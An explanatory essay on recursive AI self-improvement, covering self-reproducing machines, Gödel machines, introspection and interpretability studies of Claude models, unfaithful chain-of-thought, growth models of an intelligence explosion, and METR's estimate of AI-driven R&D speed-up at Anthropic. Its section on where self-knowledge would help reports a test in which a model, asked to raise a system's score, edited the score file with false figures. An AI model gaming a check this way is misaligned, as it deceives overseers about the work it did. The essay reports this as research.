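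A few published systems have improved their method of improving, at least on particular tasks. People still controlled the tests, and the models' weights usually stayed fixed. Among the comparisons for which Chen, Zhu and Zheng list the number of rounds, the longest covers the original improver and four rounds of updates, and they don't say that the budgets were equal.

This falls short of Sunehag's definition of recursive self-improvement. When both improvers start from the same system, the experiment shows which is better at improving that system, but not whether the improved system can make its own next improvement with as few resources, since the easiest improvements may already have been made.

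## Must a system understand itself in order to improve itself?

The agents in A-Evolve-Training improved a language model without finding out what its weights did. But people who improve by reflecting first have to notice what they are doing, as Clark's chess player had to notice her habit with the queen before she could correct it. If machines also need this kind of self-knowledge, the lack of it might explain why so many improvement loops level off after a few rounds.

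Zhang and colleagues argue for something like this in their July 2026 paper, which also reviews the evidence that models correct their own reasoning badly. Their argument builds on von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines.

### Machines that copy themselves

A car factory is more complicated than the cars it builds, and cars can't build other cars. Living things reproduce without a factory, and some of their descendants are more complex than they are. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann presented his theory of this difference in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. In his theory, machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. He never defined complexity exactly, but he used it to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do.

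To copy itself, a machine that builds from a plan needs a plan of itself. But if the plan is part of the machine, the machine also seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using one plan in two ways. His machine has a builder that makes whatever a plan describes, a copier that duplicates a plan without interpreting it, and a controller that runs both. The plan describes these three parts but not itself. The controller has the copier duplicate the plan, has the builder make a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

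A program can print its own text in a similar way. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole line. `%r` marks where a quoted piece of text goes, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The final instruction inserts the template into itself at `%r` and prints the result, which is exactly the line above. The program never opens its own source file.

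The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem. For any procedure *f* that a computer can carry out and that turns every program's text into the text of some program, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. For example, if *f* turns any text into a program that prints the length of that text, then *e* prints its own length. In general, a programmer can write instructions that refer to "my own text", and some program will carry them out. One such program simulates its own first thousand steps, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called introspection.

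The self-printing program has only a limited kind of introspection, since it has a complete description of itself but no way to evaluate whether it is a good program.

### A machine that proves its improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that uses its own description to improve. It starts with a program for its task and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, statements it takes as given, about its hardware, its environment, its initial code and the rewards it receives. The second program looks for a change to the code and a proof that

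*u*(change now) > *u*(leave the code as it is),

where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect in future. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. If the machine left its code alone, it would go on searching and might find something better. The proof therefore has to show that changing now beats waiting.

A Gödel machine might prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. But nobody knows how to prove, before training a language model, that better data will make it good at chemistry. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, relies on test scores instead of proofs.

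### The proposed threshold

Zhang and colleagues describe a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a changed version. They conjecture that AI has a threshold like von Neumann's, above which a system can keep improving without human help and below which improvement stalls or reverses. In their view, a system crosses the threshold once it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and fix its faults.

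Their theorems establish less than this. One shows that their program can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program accepts every change and stores one text after another until it reaches the right one. Reaching a text of 100 binary digits this way would take more than 10³⁰ steps. So the program can change any part of its code, but the proof doesn't show that it gets better at anything.

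According to another theorem, a program that can make any chosen edit to any part of its code, without being given that code from outside, needs a full internal description of itself. The proof is that being able to make any edit includes being able to make none, which requires the program to write out its whole text. But an AI agent can open the file that contains its code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system doesn't need the internal description, though they don't count it as autonomous. I don't see why reading a file should make improvement any less sustainable. A system can also make useful edits without being able to make every possible one.

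They also prove that no general method can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. But a system can still recognise many particular improvements, such as a change that makes a program give the same answers in half the time.

The theorems therefore describe what complete self-rewriting requires. The threshold for sustained improvement rests on the analogy with von Neumann, and Zhang and colleagues label it a conjecture. They judge that today's models show only "quasi-introspection" and that nobody has shown them to cross the threshold. A running model can't read its own weights, which are far too large to fit in its input. Writing out a chain of thought lets it work for longer, but it is working on text and doesn't simulate the network that produces that text. When a model says it is unsure, it may only be repeating what people write in similar situations. Zhang and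 colleagues present this assessment as a judgement about how the models work, and it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

### Improvement without insight

Von Neumann's machines could improve without any insight. Suppose the plan also describes an extra tool, and copying errors occasionally change the plan. An error in the description of the builder will probably leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error that improves the tool passes to every descendant. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that evolution could make such machines progressively more complex. Crossing von Neumann's threshold requires a plan that the machine can copy and use, but no part of the machine has to understand the plan, since the copier never interprets it.

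Zhang and colleagues describe this process, but elsewhere in the paper they place all undirected change below the threshold. That can't be right when selection follows the changes, because evolution produced the human brain through undirected changes and selection.

Engineers also improve models they don't understand. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described a structure inside the company's Claude models that had "emerged on its own" in training. The company had already released several models that contained it.

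An AI building a successor could work as these engineers do, by training a small trial version, testing it and keeping the changes that helped. It would be studying another system, so it wouldn't need to introspect.

Understanding a problem would still reduce the number of experiments needed to fix it. Suppose a model is bad at long calculations for one of 50 possible reasons, and each takes a day to test. Testing them in random order takes 25.5 days on average. A diagnosis that narrows the list to five reduces this to three days. The diagnosis could come from introspection, but it could also come from a person, another model or earlier test results.

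### What Gödel's theorem limits

Some people think logic rules out self-improvement based on self-understanding. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* gives a typical version of this argument, mostly in text that Benzon generated with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to this argument, a system can't be both the thing being examined and the framework that examines it, so something about the system will always stay hidden from it. The paper equates this with what Kurt Gödel proved about arithmetic.

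Gödel proved something narrower in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some true statements about numbers can't be proved from those axioms. A system can still describe itself. Gödel's proof depends on describing the formulas of arithmetic within arithmetic, and the one-line Python program reproduces itself in full.

The theorem does restrict a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber says the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. This doesn't worry him, because people couldn't prove the benefit either. A related result, which Zhang and colleagues call the Löbian obstacle, is that a consistent formal system can't prove its own reasoning is sound, so a machine can't fully certify a successor that reasons in the same way.

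But a system can test a change instead of proving that it helps, just as a doctor can learn from a trial that a drug works. Tests can mislead, and no finite number of them can guarantee that a successor is better. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can be certain of, but improvement doesn't require certainty. The Darwin Gödel Machine doubled its score by rewriting its own code, which suggests that the theorem doesn't forbid self-improvement.

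The conversation with Claude also includes the better, practical point that a model wouldn't learn what its weights do just by seeing them. People who study models face the same difficulty and have made some progress with it.

### Planting a thought

To find out whether a model can report its own states, researchers need to know what those states are, and one way to know is to insert them. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Claude models as they prepared to answer "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for "dust".

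Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations. He then added a pattern representing a concept, such as dust, and asked whether the model noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept correctly. The order excluded cases in which the model inferred the injection from what it had already written.

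Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

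When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. This is closer to how a model would look for its own faults, since nobody would have told it what kind to expect.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using those activations. But its report was still wrong, much like those of the people who explained choices they hadn't made.

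It's also unclear whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn by watching them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage when the models predicted their own grammatical judgements.

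### The part a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a structure that gives a clearer idea of what models can report. For each word, they worked out which pattern of activations would make a model more likely to say it, either immediately or later, on average over a thousand texts. They did this by averaging the derivative ∂*y*/∂*h*, which measures how a small change in one layer's activations *h* affects the final layer's activations *y*. They call combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space.

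Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, the pattern for "soccer" was prominent in its J-space. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said rugby. In similar trials with countries, animals and other categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

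They then used Lindsey's method to find a fuller pattern for each concept, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part alone still worked 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the rest at the same strength worked 5 per cent of the time. So a model's reports seem to draw on a small part of what it represents.

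The J-space matters for difficult thinking. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, when the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Much of Claude's other processing doesn't use the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, it said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model's explanation of its own writing may therefore draw on something different from what produced the writing.

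The researchers also trained a model on what to say if someone interrupted it during a task and asked it to reflect. They never trained it on its behaviour in the task itself, yet it behaved less dishonestly even when nobody interrupted. Removing the new patterns from its J-space undid most of the improvement. This is the closest machine parallel to Clark's view that putting thoughts into words changes how people think. But people chose the principles and ran the training, and although the model became more honest, there was no sign that it got better at improving itself.

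### Written reasoning as a record

A chain of thought would be a convenient source of self-knowledge if it recorded how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes several ways to check whether it does. Researchers can cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake. If a serious mistake in one step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

Researchers can also plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a test in which they add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", choosing an answer the model hadn't given. They look only at cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, they usually conclude that the reasoning is unfaithful. The paper objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.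 This is fair, since an explanation can leave something out and still describe steps that mattered. But an agent trying to work out why it changed its answer would need to know about the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem on ordinary questions, without planted hints. Models sometimes justified answers that came from an unstated bias, or used plainly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had both faults. An agent that rereads its reasoning to find out why it failed may therefore correct a step that didn't cause the failure.

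### Where self-knowledge would help

Machines can improve, and build better machines, without understanding themselves. How much self-knowledge would help depends on what they are trying to improve.

Self-understanding would help a system most directly with revising its answers. A model that could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong could run computationally intensive checks only on those. This requires only metacognition, like that of the monkeys that declined tests. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are better than smaller ones at judging their own answers.

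Test scores already show where a model is weak, but self-knowledge would help it improve a skill if it revealed the cause of the weakness. For now, outside instruments look more promising for this than asking the model. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to raise a system's score, and it edited the score file instead of improving the system. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. An AI agent could use the same instrument on a copy of itself, but it would be studying the copy from outside, as the researchers did.

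Rewriting weights directly would take far more knowledge than any model has shown. The J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time, not a map of billions of weights. A model's knowledge of itself also might not apply to a successor with a different design.

Understanding, from whatever source, would help most where trial and error is slowest. An agent can test changes to its scaffold many times a day, so it can make many bad guesses and still improve. Nobody can repeat the initial training of a large model that often, so a system that could predict which changes would work might make much faster progress there than one that had to try them all.

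## When would repeated improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

Chalmers compared steady gains with gains that halve each time, but he chose the percentages for illustration. To find out which pattern AI research would follow, researchers have borrowed an equation from economics that covers both. If *A* is an AI system's ability and *t* is time, then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

The left side is the speed at which ability rises, ^ means "to the power of", and *k* sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, *r*, determines how much a rise in ability speeds up further improvement. When *r* is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed, so ability grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. As ability rises, that percentage falls if *r* is below 1 and increases if *r* is above 1.

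Suppose *k* is 1 and ability starts at 1.

| Time | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 20 | about 2,150 |
| 3.33 | 10 | 28 | no finite value |

With *r* at 1.3, the curve has a vertical asymptote at time 3.33, so it passes every finite number before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real ability to become infinite. Some limit would set in first, but the curve could still describe a large part of the rise.

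### Where does the exponent come from?

Most recent work starts from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate by 19 per cent when β is 0.3, and by 46 per cent when β is 0.9. In these terms, Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns is that β is large.

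Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let *C* be the available computing power and let *A* be the amount of research that each unit of it can do. The workforce is then *C* × *A*, and putting this in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If the hardware stays fixed, *δ* × *C*^λ is just a constant, so this is the first equation again with

*r* = 1 + λ − β.

Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller. With λ at 0.6, the three columns of the table correspond to β at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

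Some papers use the letter *r* for the ratio λ/β instead. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, this ratio is 2 while the growth exponent is 1.3, so readers can't compare the numbers directly. But both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates. The ratio, called the returns ratio below, is easier to estimate.

In this version of the model, *A* measures how cheaply AI systems do research, not how intelligent they are, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But this bound assumes that adding equally capable AI researchers always gets more done, which may not be true.

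### What if improvements arrive in steps?

The equation also assumes every tiny gain in ability starts helping at once. In practice, developers have to finish training a model before it can do research. Suppose *r* is still 1.3, but the system can use its improvements only once per unit of time. Its ability starts at 1 and rises to 2, then 4.5, then 11.5 at time 3. With continuous feedback, it would have reached about 2,150 by then.

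Growth still speeds up. Ability doubles in the first step, rises 2.6-fold in the third, and rises 8.3-fold in the seventh, reaching about 6,100. But there is no vertical asymptote at time 3.33 or later, because a finite number of finite increases can't add up to infinity.

In his August 2026 paper, Ord works out what growth to a vertical asymptote would require. The generation time, his term for how long one full turn of the improvement loop takes, has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Ord also requires the total gain in ability to grow without limit, which it does not in Chalmers's second series.

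Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, and whether a system reaches an asymptote depends almost entirely on how quickly its turns get shorter. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its ability by 2^*A* on every turn, an extraordinarily large gain, but never reaches an asymptote because its generation time shrinks only as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the turn. Another system adds only 1/*n* to its ability on each turn, but it does reach an asymptote because its generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

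Growth can therefore be faster than exponential forever without approaching an asymptote. With continuous feedback, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as when ability, *A*, rises at a rate of *A* × log *A*. Ord suggests this might occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became a little more productive as the others made more discoveries to build on. With a fixed generation time, it happens whenever doubling ability more than doubles the gain from the next turn.

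### Two years, one year, half a year

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with shrinking generation times in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. He considered what would happen if AI systems running on those computers did the research that made them faster. If the first doubling took two years, later ones would follow the same pattern as Chalmers's speed explosion, each taking half as long as the last. The series

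2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

adds up to 4, so the curve for speed has a vertical asymptote at four years. The machines never get better at improving by more than a factor of two per turn, so if each turn took two years, growth would be merely exponential.

Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but keeping computers on this path has taken more and more researchers. If each doubling took 40 per cent more work than the one before, the steps would take 2 years, 1.4 years, 0.98 years and so on, for a total of about 6.7 years instead of 4. If each took twice as much work as the one before, every step would take two years and progress would not accelerate.

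A minimum generation time also removes the asymptote. Suppose nobody can design, make and install a faster computer in less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before. Computers are then 16 times as fast after 3.75 years, but every later doubling takes three months. From that point, speed rises 16-fold each year, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

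Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is likely. Replacing the machines that print chips might take decades, and improving the initial training of a language model takes months. Rewriting a scaffold can take seconds, but an agent that rewrites only its scaffold will probably run out of useful changes. In a 2025 report on the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, but according to Ord, they didn't suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

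If an explosion happens, he expects growth to accelerate while machines replace people in the loop and each turn of the loop gets shorter. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a fast exponential, then flatten as ability approached some ceiling. The limits of silicon chips or a lack of training data might set that ceiling, so it could be well below the highest possible intelligence.

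### What do past returns suggest?

Whether growth accelerates depends on λ and β, which nobody can observe directly. Eth and Davidson estimated the returns ratio by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For example, if software efficiency quadruples while cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of effort, so the ratio is 2. They assumed that AI already did all AI research and asked whether progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware.

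*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4. It also lists later estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and an earlier one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
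| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. These figures also come from a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the ratio overstates what researchers could achieve without it.

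### Would the loop run short of experiments?

This is the main dispute about a software intelligence explosion, because testing a new training method usually means training a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the hardware stayed the same, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

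Perhaps better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If it is close to zero, researchers and computing power are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and adding researchers alone achieves very little.

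In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from data on four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing, they got 2.58, which suggests that scarce computing power wouldn't stop the loop. When they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of the largest current models, they got −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero and suggests that scarce computing power would stop the loop. The results differ because the largest models kept growing, so a laboratory with ten times the computing power might not be able to run any more full-scale experiments.

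The dispute therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of that gain was independent of scale, so small experiments would have shown much less benefit.

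Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how this could stall progress. Suppose ability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is now the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays at 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it further has no effect. They also offer a less pessimistic explanation of Gundlach's result. Researchers expected to have more computing power each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that would work best on a fixed amount. If computing power stopped growing, they might find such methods.

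Efficiency gains would also ease the shortage. A method that halves the computation needed to train a model of a given size lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at that size. This helps if the laboratory can keep learning from such models, but not if each advance requires experiments on a larger one.

More historical data is unlikely to settle this, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get, which would be expensive, or running the experiment with AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

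### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson started from full automation, but people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback at today's level of automation could already sustain an acceleration if human labour and computing power stopped growing. Their condition is that three effects multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on ability) > 1.

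Each elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The elasticities multiply because each effect feeds into the next around the loop, so one weak effect can offset two strong ones.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or about 15 per cent for each point.

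They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On this estimate, the feedback helps but can't sustain an acceleration.

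The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also covers only people's work. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work contributes a third of total research effort, making people four times as productive raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

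But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points, the last six would have added about 18 per cent each, which is above the threshold. Allowing for the one-third share as well reduces this to about 6 per cent. So the conclusion that feedback was still too weak seems reasonable, but it depends on a survey and a cost share that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the feedback is getting stronger.

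In a July research note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill say the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Could the loop pass 1 and then fade?

An acceleration could also begin and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, AI might be very good at improving the low-level code that runs a model on its chips, because speed is easy to test. But if that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Further progress would then depend on the parts of the training process where AI helps less.

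The acceleration might also be limited to certain skills, as Chalmers recognised. Progress in medicine or management, for example, might depend on data that more efficient algorithms can't supply.

More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips and data for further improvement. If the software loop contributed 0.6 towards the threshold of 1 and these economic loops added 0.5, together they could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. It would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, because companies would have to build chip factories and power stations.

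A single measurement is therefore hard to interpret. Ord points out that a return above 1 over some range of ability is only limited evidence of an explosion, because the return can fall later, and that a return below 1 is only limited evidence against one. He recommends also tracking how the return changes and how short the generation time can become.

### Why cheaper AI can't replace more capable AI

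Tadepalli questions the assumption that a large enough number of AI researchers can make up for any lack of ability. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He thinks this is implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

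If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half, but they still have to do it however efficient the AI becomes. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well extra work on one task can replace work on another, research output can never exceed about six times what the people could produce alone. To go beyond that, AI has to take over more of the tasks.

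Now suppose that AI learns to do nearly all the tasks but becomes no more efficient. If the laboratory has 1,000 people and enough computing power for AI to do the work of another 1,000, its output can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Taking on new tasks divides the same computing power among more tasks. Efficiency gains in effect add AI researchers, as population growth adds human ones in Kremer's account.

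An explosion therefore needs a returns ratio above 1 for both capability and efficiency, and the lower ratio determines the pace in the long run. Tadepalli estimated both ratios from recent trends.

He combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold per year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold per year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

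For capability, he used METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software. He then estimated how much research consists of longer tasks, and concluded that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work it couldn't do before. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

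The capability estimate relies on a bold extrapolation. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of longer tasks to 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last months, and they seldom have the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Ord also warns that a time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it still couldn't do other things well.

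### What does 49 per cent mean?

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. In 49 per cent of them, both ratios were above 1. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the range for yearly efficiency growth matters more than all the others together. Estimates of that growth from his four sources vary more than tenfold. The highest is based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on GPQA, and would give a ratio of 1.36. The lowest counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and would give a ratio of about 0.1. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth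 of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. Tadepalli gives an alternative measure of research input that includes it, and this measure grew about 3.2-fold a year. Using that growth rate instead of staff growth lowers the central efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80. Even 0.80 may be too high, because the calculation doesn't cover what would happen if computing power for experiments stopped growing. But the model also leaves out AI systems that are better than any person at choosing what to investigate, which could make an explosion more likely.

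This result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration at AI's current ability. Tadepalli asked whether the feedback would eventually become strong enough if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued. By then, AI would be doing much more of the research.

Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee rapid acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, with a ratio of 1.07, doubling cumulative research effort eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. Ten doublings, which multiply that effort about a thousandfold, raise it by 62 per cent. With a ratio of 2.21, near the top of his range for the lower of the two, one doubling more than doubles the growth rate. Both cases count as explosions in the 49 per cent.

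A loop that falls short of the threshold can still matter. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

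## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a checkable result, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

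According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, and records of the computing power used in training. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees but didn't try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

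### How METR measured the pace

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

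The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The assumptions matter because the benchmarks have no natural unit. If many questions are of nearly the same difficulty, a slightly better model can solve them all at once, which makes a small improvement look large.

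When METR included models from every developer, the increase was only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration even if nothing new was helping Anthropic's researchers.

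### A faster trend or one big jump?

A single unusually good model can also make a trend look steeper. Suppose AECI kept rising by 15 points a year, but one much larger model added another 14. The gain after one year would be 29 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. After two years, the gain would be 44 points with the single jump and 58 with the faster pace, so the scores of later models would show whether the pace had increased.

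Anthropic's Mythos models, which belong to a larger family than its earlier Opus models, might have caused a single jump in pace. But METR also had scores for later, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. These models' scores made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump.

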